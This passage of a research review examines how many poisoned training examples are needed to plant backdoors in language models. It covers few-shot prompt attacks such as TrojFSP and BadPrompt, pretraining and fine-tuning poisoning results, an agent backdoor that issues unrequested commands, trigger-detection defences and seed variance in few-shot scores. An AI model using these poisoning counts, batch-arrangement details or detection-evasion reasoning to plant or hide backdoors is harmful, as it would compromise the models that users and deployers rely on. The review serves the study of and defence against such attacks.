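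Because α and β change together, the table can't show how much of the rise in ASR came from the extra poisoned examples. Some of it may have come from giving less weight to clean target-class reviews, which tied the trigger more closely to the target label. Separating the two effects would require changing α while holding β fixed, which would unbalance the classes.

A second test kept α and β at 1/2 and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned examples grew in proportion to the number of clean ones.

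| Examples per class | Poisoned examples | Clean prompt's accuracy | Backdoored prompt's CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 71.7% | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| 16 | 8 | 78.1% | 77.5% | 99.3% |
| 32 | 16 | 80.6% | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| 64 | 32 | 81.6% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| 128 | 64 | 82.1% | 82.0% | 99.9% |

ASR is nearly flat from 16 examples per class upward but almost 20 points lower at eight. This suggests that reliable attacks need a minimum of somewhere between eight and 16 examples per class, at least for this method on this dataset. Even below that minimum, an attack that works four times in five could still be useful to an attacker. The backdoor lowered CA by 0.7 points with eight examples per class and by 0.6 with 16, so the smallest training set weakened the attack but barely increased the damage to CA.

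The two tables together suggest that the limit depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on the size of the dataset. Four poisoned examples gave an ASR of 79.8% with eight examples per class and 84.9% with 16, so doubling the dataset added about five points. Going from four poisoned examples to eight in the larger dataset added another 14. The comparison is rough, because β differs between the two settings with four poisoned examples and each figure is an average of only five runs.

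On this reading, TrojFSP needs about eight poisoned examples for near-perfect results, which is close to what ProAttack needed, even though ProAttack leaves the labels correct and retrains the model. The first two views therefore differ less on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs than on what else the attacker must do to keep the model accurate.

### Whether small datasets cause the damage

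TrojFSP's final results rule out the strong claim that small training sets prevent attackers from planting backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on five datasets, with 16 examples per class. Across the 15 pairings, the attack success rate ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and accuracy on clean inputs was 0.4 to 3.1 points lower than with a clean prompt. The abstract reports a success rate of over 99%, but only six of the 15 pairings reached that level.

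GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had the largest losses in clean accuracy. Four of its five losses exceeded two points, while every loss in the two smaller models was below two points. Three models are too few to establish that larger models lose more clean accuracy.

Low starting accuracy makes some of these results less impressive. On SST-2, the clean soft prompt scored 78.1%, well below the 92.7% that Gao and colleagues reached by training the whole model. On SST-5, the clean prompt for RoBERTa-large scored 33.1%. Guessing would give 20% with five equal classes, so a backdoor that lowers accuracy by half a point there has little accuracy above chance to damage.

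As with BadPrompt, no ASR is reported for an unpoisoned model. Paraphrasing can blur a review's meaning, so rewriting one in the trigger's sentence structure might sometimes produce the target label even without a backdoor.

There is better support for the weaker claim that small datasets make damage likely unless the attacker takes precautions. One piece of evidence comes from EP, an older attack that alters the model's internal vectors for the trigger words. Its CA was near chance in Cai and colleagues' few-shot comparison, but between 89% and 97% on the same five datasets in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), where the attacker used the full training sets of between 1,500 and 8,000 examples. In the 2023 paper, EP's ASR was also above 95% on four of the five datasets. Both experiments used RoBERTa-large with DART, but other differences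 in the set-up may have contributed to the gap in CA.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off in image classifiers in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* They tested six established attacks on classifiers with five classes and five training images per class, and none achieved both a high ASR and high accuracy on clean images. Their own attack altered all 25 training images and reached an ASR of 89.1%. The backdoored model's accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 71.4% for a clean model.

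Freezing the model also seems to lower CA. BadPrompt had a CA of 92.0% on SST-2 when it could change the whole model, but only 68.0% when Zheng and colleagues reran it with the model frozen. Freezing lowers the accuracy of a clean prompt too, but by less. The unaided attack had both little data and few trainable parameters, so its CA of 56.5% can't be attributed to the data alone. A sentence structure is probably also harder to learn from a few examples than a fixed word.

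More recent attacks can leave accuracy almost unchanged. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a CA of 91.0% on Gemma-3-4B, compared with 91.7% for the clean model. CA stayed stable as the poisoning rate rose, and ASR levelled off at a poisoning rate of about 5%. In a training set of 32 examples, 5% is only one or two, so an attacker can't assume that the same rate would be enough.

### Using a few clean examples to detect triggers

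Small datasets can also make defence harder. Many defences use a large sample to estimate what normal inputs look like, and a few-shot user doesn't have one. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* proposes masking-differential prompting, a defence that needs only the user's 16 examples per class. It leaves the backdoor in place and tries to detect inputs that contain the trigger as they arrive.

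The defence relies on the trigger affecting the model's answer more than the rest of the input does. Hiding a random word in an ordinary review usually changes the answer only slightly. In a triggered review, hiding an ordinary word also changes it little, but hiding part of the trigger changes it sharply. The effect of hiding a random word therefore varies more between attempts in a triggered review than in an ordinary one.

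To measure this, the user first runs the few clean examples through the model and records the probability it assigns to every possible word at the blank. These records are reference points, or anchors. For each new input, the defence measures how far the model's probabilities are from each anchor, which gives 32 distances in a two-class task. It then masks about a fifth of the words at random, measures the distances again, and checks how much the anchors' ranking from nearest to farthest has changed. After 50 rounds of masking, it flags the input if the amount of change varied by more than a set threshold. The user can also tune the prompt to make clean inputs less sensitive to masking.

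The experiments covered five attacks on five datasets, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean inputs by mistake. The new defence missed between zero and 10.9% of triggered inputs, with a median of 4.4%. STRIP, an older defence that swaps in words from other training examples, missed between 60% and 99%, probably because it had so few examples to draw from. ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence improbable, missed fewer triggered inputs than the new defence in three cases, although the paper describes the new defence as the best in every case.

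When the defence used the anchors, less than 5% of triggered inputs on SST-2 escaped detection, compared with between 25% and 73% when it tracked only the model's confidence in its answer. Detection improved steadily as the number of examples per class rose from four to 64, and 16 was often enough. It was weaker with prompts made of ordinary words, and in one case 38% of triggered inputs escaped.

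In these experiments, only the defender was limited to a few examples. The attacker poisoned 10% of the full training set, or about 690 examples on SST-2, and gave the user a model that already contained the backdoor. The results suggest that 32 clean examples can be enough to detect a backdoor planted with hundreds of poisoned ones, but they don't show that few-shot training makes the backdoor harder to plant.

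### Whether attackers must trade success against detection

The same paper argues that the defence puts the attacker in a dilemma, since a trigger that dominates the input is effective but easy to detect. The proof covers a simplified case with two possible answers, one anchor and an input of w words, one of which is the trigger. The defence masks one word at a time. Let κ⁺ be the lowest probability of the target label while the trigger is visible, and κ⁻ the highest probability once the trigger is masked. An effective attack needs κ⁺ above 1/2, and the proof assumes κ⁻ is below 1/2.

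Let h(p) be the distance from the anchor when the target label has probability p, and let γ be the detection threshold. Of the w possible maskings, one hides the trigger and w − 1 leave it visible. If one value in a set of w differs from all the others by a gap g, their standard deviation is g√(w − 1)/w. To escape detection, the attacker must keep this at or below γ, which gives:

$$\left|h(\kappa^+)-h(\kappa^-)\right|\leq\frac{w}{\sqrt{w-1}}\,\gamma$$

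For a 17-word review, the gap is at most 4.25 times the threshold. A stronger trigger raises κ⁺ and widens the gap, so the attacker has to limit the trigger's influence on the model.

But this limits the model's confidence rather than the ASR. A trigger that pushes the probability of the target label just past 1/2 on every input would still have an ASR of 100%. The paper also derives a condition under which even such a weak trigger would be detectable, but it requires the model to be accurate on clean inputs and stable when words are masked. The dilemma is therefore strict only for models that meet both requirements, which few-shot models don't always do.

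All five attacks in the experiments predate the defence, so none was designed to stay under its threshold. They use words or sentences as triggers. TrojFSP's trigger is the structure of the whole sentence, so masking one word may not remove it, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The paper leaves to future work BadPrompt's setting, in which the user runs the returned model without further tuning.

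For TrojFSP, Zheng and colleagues tested a different defence, which removes the prompt tokens that seem least important. On RoBERTa-large, it reduced ASR from 99.3% to 40.9% but also lowered CA from 77.5% to 73.7%, a larger loss than the backdoor had caused. *PromptFix* (2024) tries to remove backdoors with less damage by freezing the backdoored model and adding two sets of trainable tokens. Training uses one set to imitate the worst trigger it can find and the other to cancel that trigger's effect.

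## The view that the number needed is roughly fixed, whatever the amount of clean data

In the TrojFSP experiments, doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) more than doubling the whole training set did. Souly and colleagues argue more generally that, in much larger datasets, an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data.

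Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. If success depended on the poisoning rate, large models would be hard to attack because their training sets are so big. Souly and colleagues' largest model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that, a rate used in earlier research, would take about 155,000 documents of the average length in their experiments. If success depended instead on the number of poisoned documents, a few hundred might be enough for both that model and one a twentieth of its size.

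### Training from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. With three seeds for each of these 24 configurations, they trained 72 models.

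These runs used the backdoor that produces gibberish. It succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. With 250 documents, it raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, above the threshold of 50. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

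These results place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, though it may differ between models, for example 110 for one and 240 for another. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore changed by a factor of less than 2.5 between the smallest and largest datasets, while the amount of text grew 43-fold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the poisoning rate had determined success, the number needed would also have grown 43-fold.

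The larger models also had more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size could have hidden a real diluting effect of clean data. The extra runs with the two smaller models reduce this problem by varying the data fourfold while keeping the model the same. A fixed rate would have required four times as many poisoned documents, which doesn't fit between 100 and 250, so these runs rule out a proportional rule. They could still have missed a weaker dependence on clean data, such as a requirement that grew with the square root of the dataset, which would only have doubled.

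The timing of the backdoor's appearance gives some separate support for this view. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to work at a similar stage of training in all eight combinations. By then, each model had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

### Why denser batches need more poison

Souly and colleagues then tried their English-to-German backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. ASR again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. Runs at low rates took longer to reach the same number of them.

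The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how they were arranged. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model once per batch, which is called a gradient step. When poisoned samples made up a larger share of each batch that contained any, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may need a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 samples, so 1,000 poisoned samples would be spread over about ten steps if they filled a tenth of each batch, but over only two if they filled half. In another test, every sample in the batch was poisoned, and the attack took four batches, or about 4,000 samples, to reach a high ASR.

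This is a hypothesis that they leave to future work. If it's right, the 250 documents in the main experiment were arranged favourably, because they were scattered through billions of tokens and most would have fallen in separate batches, each contributing a training step. The number of poisoned examples would also be partly a proxy for the number of training steps that include them, and the two numbers differ when training passes over the same examples many times.

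### Fine-tuning Llama and GPT-3.5

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The total dataset ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and training passed over it once. They plotted the median of five runs at each setting and fitted a formula to the results:

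$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | ASR with 1,000 examples in total | ASR with 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

Solving for β shows how slowly the requirement grows with the dataset:

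$$\beta=\frac{\ln\ln n-\ln\ln(0.86/\mathrm{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

Only the first term depends on n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that term by about 0.51, and dividing by ln(1/0.86), about 0.15, gives 3.4. So this hundredfold increase requires three or four more poisoned examples, whatever the desired ASR.

The formula only approximates the results. Its predicted ASR never exceeds 86%, but one model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

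The result is also limited because the dataset always contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. These refusals teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data does little to weaken the backdoor, but it doesn't test what happens when direct counterexamples are scarce or plentiful.

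Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor passed an 80% attack success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, though most of these settings had only one to three runs. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples than it had with Llama, and the cause is unclear because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains the model.

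The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% ASR at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at the highest. The "near-constant" claim therefore applies to increasing the dataset size while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same.

### What later clean training does

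The near-constant number also depends on mixing the poisoned examples evenly into the data. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought ASR close to zero. Putting 100 or more at the end worked well, but 20 did not. With a learning rate that shrank during training, placing them at the end mostly failed because the model was hardly changing by then.

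In Pythia, ASR fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. Every version started near 100%, but the speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been arranged. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour lowered ASR faster. After Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 models with 90 or 180 examples, training them on 100 German questions answered in English cut ASR to below 30%. The 250 documents were therefore enough to plant a backdoor, but the experiments don't establish how many are needed for one to survive the training that normally follows.

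### Varying poisoned and clean examples separately

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, so that a cue in its context would make it issue a command nobody had requested. They used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They did 161 runs, with four seeds for each combination in the range where the attack began to work, and counted the backdoor as installed if ASR reached 90%.

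No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up about 49% of the data. Runs commonly installed it from about 1,000 examples, although near the boundary the outcome depended on the random seed.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned samples matters and the poisoning rate does not. They argue partly from the fact that installations don't rise steadily with the rate, but this part of their argument is weak. Below a rate of 15%, the backdoor was installed in none of 18 runs. In successive ten-point bands from 15% to 65%, it was installed in 7%, 46%, 35%, 48% and 85% of runs, and above 65% it was installed in all four. The share clearly rises with the rate, apart from one dip in a band of only 17 runs.

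The failures below 750 are better evidence. Runs with almost half of their data poisoned failed, while 22 of the 48 runs with a rate between 25% and 35% succeeded because they contained more poisoned examples. But the paper acknowledges that runs with less data also had fewer training steps, since every run made two passes over its data. With the paper's usual batch size of 32, a run with 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples would have had about 97 steps, compared with about 261 for one with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean. Some of the small, heavily poisoned runs may have failed because they had too few training steps.

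### Clean examples keep the backdoor tied to its trigger

The amount of clean data did make a large difference to whether models with an installed backdoor issued the extra command only when the trigger was present or on ordinary requests as well. Pallakonda and colleagues call a backdoor conditional if the command appears on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors were conditional, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

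The paper also breaks the results down by the number of clean examples:

| Clean examples | Installed runs | Conditional | Median share of untriggered prompts that produced the extra command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, the typical "installed" model issued the command almost every time, with or without the trigger. Like the classifier that answers "negative" to every review, it had a high ASR without learning the trigger. Only 38 of the 63 installations were backdoors, meaning that the behaviour depended on a trigger.

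The table also gives reason to doubt the rule that there must be at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With 1,988 or more clean examples, 34 of 35 installed backdoors were conditional, and with 1,591 or fewer, only 4 of 28 were. This split by number of clean examples separates conditional backdoors from the rest better than the rule does. The split was chosen after seeing the results, and the runs with more clean data were also longer. Even so, it leaves open whether the attacker needs a certain ratio of clean to poisoned examples or a certain number of clean ones.

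### When more clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can have effects besides keeping a backdoor conditional on its trigger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on 600 requests to name a bird, each answered with a bird name no longer in use. Every request began with the same user's name, which served as the trigger. They then asked the models general questions and counted the answers that sounded like they came from the nineteenth century.

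After training on the 600 poisoned examples alone, the models showed the backdoor behavior in at most 10% of answers to triggered questions. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users received current bird names, raised the rate to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma-3-4b-it, while the rate for questions without the trigger stayed low. When a Gemma training set of the same total size contained only 100 poisoned examples, the rate for triggered questions was 7.7%. The number of poisoned examples therefore still mattered, but 600 had little effect without the clean data.

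Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In a stripped-down version, the strength of the behaviour on a poisoned example is a + b, where a is the part the model attributes to the task and b the part it attributes to the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so training on poisoned examples alone determines a + b but not how it is divided, and most of it may end up in a. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so training on them pushes a towards zero, and b has to account for the rest.

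The same reasoning would explain the results of Pallakonda and colleagues. Their test prompts came from the same kind of task as the training data, so a model with a large *a* would issue the extra command with or without the cue, as happened when there were few clean examples. Clarke and colleagues tested on unrelated questions, where *a* contributes nothing, so the same shortage of clean data looked like a failed attack.

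The claim that clean data hardly matters may need a qualification, because clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger can help the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that unrelated clean data has little effect on a backdoor, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it weakened the effect somewhat. In most of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples did not directly display the behaviour being measured, which is unusual for a backdoor attack. But closely matching clean data also helped the attack when they trained a small image classifier on the unwanted output itself. Its 500 poisoned examples were handwritten digits with a white patch, all mislabelled as 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched test digits from unpoisoned classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%.

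### Earlier counts of several dozen and about 100

Researchers reported attacks that used few poisoned examples before anyone tested whether the number needed stays constant as the amount of clean data changes. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack success rate of nearly 100% with about 40 poisoned examples on the film-review dataset SST-2, which has 6,900 training examples.

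That figure measures something different from the others. Gan and colleagues chose a single test sentence and rewrote correctly labelled training sentences to bring the model's internal representation of them close to that of the chosen sentence. An attack succeeded if the trained model misclassified the chosen sentence, and ASR is the success rate over 300 attempts. A successful attack with 40 examples therefore causes one sentence to be misclassified, which is far less useful to an attacker than a trigger that works on any input.

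Gan and colleagues' results also don't fit a constant number very well. Roughly 48 poisoned examples were enough on SST-2 and on the tweet dataset OLID, but the attack needed roughly 324 on AG's News. These counts come from the poisoned shares in the paper, about 0.7%, 0.4% and 0.3%. AG's News has 108,000 training examples, about 16 times as many as SST-2, and the attack needed about seven times as many poisoned ones. Gan and colleagues suggest the larger dataset as one cause, but AG's News also has four classes instead of two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

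Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put the number of poisoned examples needed at about 100 in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5 on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples were about 2% of the data. They aimed to make the model treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive, and tested it on negative texts from 13 datasets not used in training.

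With 100 relabelled examples, the model with three billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of these texts. With 100 correctly labelled examples it misclassified 55.6%, and with 400 it still reached only 77.6%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes attacks with "as few as one hundred correctly-labeled data points" as successful, which is a generous description of a rate not far above half. The claim that 100 examples are enough is better supported for relabelled examples, although in a separate comparison of ways to choose them, 100 chosen by the same method gave a rate of only about 70%.

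Wan and colleagues also show that results can change a lot while the number of poisoned examples stays the same. The 92.8% came after ten passes over the data; after two passes it was 21.4%. With a learning rate one tenth as high, it was 29.9%. In another experiment, they spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of training tasks, trying to make the model's output useless on any task. When all the poisoned examples came from two tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points if the trigger was present, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the same number came from 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

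The number and rate of poisoned samples were the same in all of these comparisons, so neither can explain the differences. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their figure of 100 fits a fixed number and a fixed rate of 2% equally well.

### How far this applies to 32 training examples

A training set of 32 examples cannot contain 250 poisoned ones, let alone 750. If BadPrompt's result with two poisoned examples is sound, there is no universal minimum, and any constant must be specific to each combination of task, model and training method. Much of the gap between two and 750 may come from repeated passes over the data and from how new the behaviour is to the model.

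The formula for Llama shows how results from large datasets can fail when applied directly to small ones. With n set to 32, it gives about 26 poisoned examples for an ASR of 80%, only four or five fewer than with n set to 1,000. Since the experiment paired each poisoned example with a clean harmful request, the attacker would need 52 examples in a dataset of 32. The formula describes how the requirement changes between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in a single pass, and the experiment doesn't support using it for smaller datasets.

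It is also hard to separate the effects of the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate in such a small set. In a set of 32, each poisoned example raises the rate by about three percentage points and, if it replaces a clean one, removes a counterexample. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, adding 250 poisoned documents made no noticeable difference to the amount of clean text. The poisoning rate could have a large effect in a few-shot experiment even if its effect can't be seen in their data.

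The findings about counterexamples probably carry over better, because they concern what the model can infer from its training data. An attack that poisons two to ten of 32 examples easily meets Pallakonda and colleagues' condition that there be at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. But if their agent needed some 2,000 clean examples to keep the backdoor conditional on its trigger, whatever the ratio, that number can't be general either, since BadPrompt kept 92% accuracy on clean film reviews with about 30.

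A direct few-shot test would keep the numbers of poisoned examples and training steps fixed while adding clean examples to every class. Zheng and colleagues came closest to this with TrojFSP. With four poisoned examples, the attack success rate rose slightly when the dataset doubled, though it should have fallen if success depended mainly on the proportion of poisoned examples. This agrees with Souly and colleagues, but it is a single rough comparison on one dataset.

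## The view that few-shot scores are too unstable to support exact counts

TrojFSP compares four and eight poisoned examples using the average of five runs for each. Two years before BadPrompt appeared, language-processing researchers had begun to question such averages for reasons unrelated to security. They found that a model trained on little data can score very differently when only the seed changes, and that many "few-shot" methods had used far more labelled examples than the stated number. Their experiments measured ordinary accuracy, so the spreads don't translate directly into spreads in attack success rate (ASR), but they do show how many runs it takes to tell two small-data results apart.

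### Changing only the seed

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the random seeds between runs. One seed set the starting values of the new classification layer, and the other set the order of the training data. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three small tasks (625 runs per task) and every combination of 15 of each kind on a larger task.

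The small tasks were RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and CoLA. The larger task used film reviews. The table gives standard deviations on a 100-point scale, but CoLA is scored by a correlation, where guessing scores zero.

| Task | Training examples | Spread over all runs | Average spread with starting values fixed | Average spread with data order fixed |
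|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Film reviews | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Part of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which did about as well as always giving the most frequent answer.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that starting values and data order contribute about equally to the variation. In the table, neither seems to contribute much alone. On RTE, fixing the starting values removes about 9% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and fixing the data order removes about 6%. Most of the variation must come from other randomness, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), or from particular combinations of starting values and data order. A data order that works with one set of starting values may fail with another.

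In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on RTE with ten seeds for the starting values and ten for data order and dropout together. The spread was again about the same whichever seed they fixed.

It is less clear whether some seeds are better in general. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds of each kind on each task and found a statistically significant difference in every case. But they picked each pair after seeing the results, from the 300 possible pairs of 25 seeds, and a simple correction for that would leave only two of the eight differences significant. They also noticed that one set of starting values ranked in the top three on all four tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and found none that was consistently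 best.

Variation across seeds can also look like progress. The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier publications that used the same model. On MRPC, the best run beat the published score of RoBERTa, a newer model. These scores overstate performance because Dodge and colleagues chose the best run and measured it on the same validation examples, of which RTE has only 277. Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of choice by resampling 50 trained models. As the number of runs to choose from grew, the selected model's validation score kept rising, but its score on separate test data eventually fell.

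### How much comes from poor training settings

Zhang and colleagues traced many of the failures to a missing step in widely used software. BERT's training relies on Adam, an algorithm that sets the size of each adjustment from running averages of earlier gradients. The averages start at zero and are unreliable at first, so the original algorithm corrects for this. The correction is equivalent to replacing the learning rate α at step t with

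$$\alpha_t=\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, usually 0.9 and 0.999. With those values, the correction multiplies the learning rate by about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The version of Adam released with BERT omitted it, so the model's tenth adjustment was more than six times as large as intended. Training on a large dataset lasts long enough for the difference to fade, but training on a small one usually ends within 1,000 steps.

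Without the correction, 48% of 50 runs on RTE had an accuracy below 55%, which is close to guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the spread on all four of the small datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested. They then tried training for longer than the usual three passes and resetting the model's top layers to random values, because they suspected those layers were too specialised to pretraining. Over 20 seeds on RTE, accuracy averaged 69.5% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points after the correction alone, and 73.1% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points after all three changes. The test set had only 139 examples, so 2.5 points is three or four answers.

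Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, independently arrived at a similar remedy. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers nearly vanished, so those layers barely learned. Their recipe restores the correction, keeps the learning rate small and makes 20 passes over the data instead of three. They compared it with the usual recipe over 25 seeds.

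| Task | Usual recipe: mean | Usual recipe: standard deviation | New recipe: mean | New recipe: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The standard deviations understate the improvement on RTE. Always giving the more frequent answer scores 53% there, so the usual recipe's mean of 50.9% implies that most of its runs failed. Failed runs have similar scores, which keeps the recipe's standard deviation small.

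Mosbach and colleagues also questioned whether small datasets cause the instability. They cut three training sets to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 seeds on each. With three passes over the smaller sets, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they instead trained for as many steps as on the full data, no run failed on two of the tasks and one failed on the third, so the failures had come from stopping too soon. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data. Some of Pallakonda and colleagues' smaller backdoor runs may also have been stopped too soon.

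Some spread remained after the fixes. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs that fitted the training data equally well still differed in accuracy on new inputs. Better optimisation can't remove this difference, because the training examples don't determine which of many well-fitting models is best, especially when there are only 32 examples.

The fixes also worked less reliably on some other models, including RoBERTa-large, which most few-shot backdoor experiments use. Mosbach and colleagues found it more stable than BERT to begin with, but when Zhang and colleagues trained it on RTE with the corrected algorithm, its accuracy averaged 78.2% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. They don't list the individual runs, but 17 runs at about 83.5% and three at about 50% would produce nearly those figures. Resetting the top layers raised the mean to 83.5% and cut the standard deviation to 1.4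 points. The same reset didn't reduce the standard deviation of ELECTRA, another pretrained model, which stayed at about 20 on CoLA.

If 15% of runs fail, an experiment with five seeds has a 44% chance of including no failures, and one with three seeds has a 61% chance.

All of these studies used at least 1,000 training examples and standard fine-tuning. Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids the randomness of a new classification layer, but Gao and colleagues concede that their results still "suffer from high variance". Few-shot experiments also usually draw a new training set for each run, which adds variation that Dodge, Zhang and Mosbach and their colleagues did not measure because they kept the training set fixed. One unusual review affects the results far more in a training set of 32 than in one of 2,500.

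### The labelled examples behind a few-shot score

Researchers have to choose a template, a learning rate and a stopping point before a few-shot method can produce a score. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers often made these choices by trying several options on a large labelled set. The model then trains on 32 examples, but the method as a whole has used hundreds or thousands.

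Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of making the choice from the few examples alone. Cross-validation holds back part of the examples, trains on the rest, measures the error on the part held back, and repeats this until every part has been held back once. Minimum description length goes through the examples in sequence and measures how well the model predicts each from the ones before it.

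Their first experiment tested templates chosen using only five worked examples. Nine language models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, completed factual statements about 41 relations, such as where a person was born. Each model saw the five examples in its input, and each relation had about 12 candidate templates. The chosen templates were five to seven points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the accuracy gap between an average template and the best.

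The chosen template also had about a 27% chance of being roughly 13% less accurate than the average one. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Raising the number of examples from five to 40 brought no consistent improvement.

The second experiment is closer to the few-shot attacks because it involved training. ADAPET was then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Perez and colleagues trained it on four different sets of 32 examples per task, and varied the stopping point and the share of words hidden during training, for 16 combinations.

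| How the settings were chosen | Average score | Standard deviation over four training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination on held-out examples | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| Average of all combinations | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| Worst combination on held-out examples | 69.4 | 1.5 |

Choosing with the 32 examples was no better than choosing at random and made the results less stable. A preliminary analysis suggested that beating a random choice would take several thousand examples.

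The best figures in both experiments are somewhat too high because Perez and colleagues picked the winner and scored it on the same held-out data. Some of ADAPET's four-point loss therefore comes from removing the luck in that choice. They also note that ADAPET's score without held-out selection falls below the published scores of two older methods, PET and iPET, but the comparison is uneven because they didn't put the older methods through the same test.

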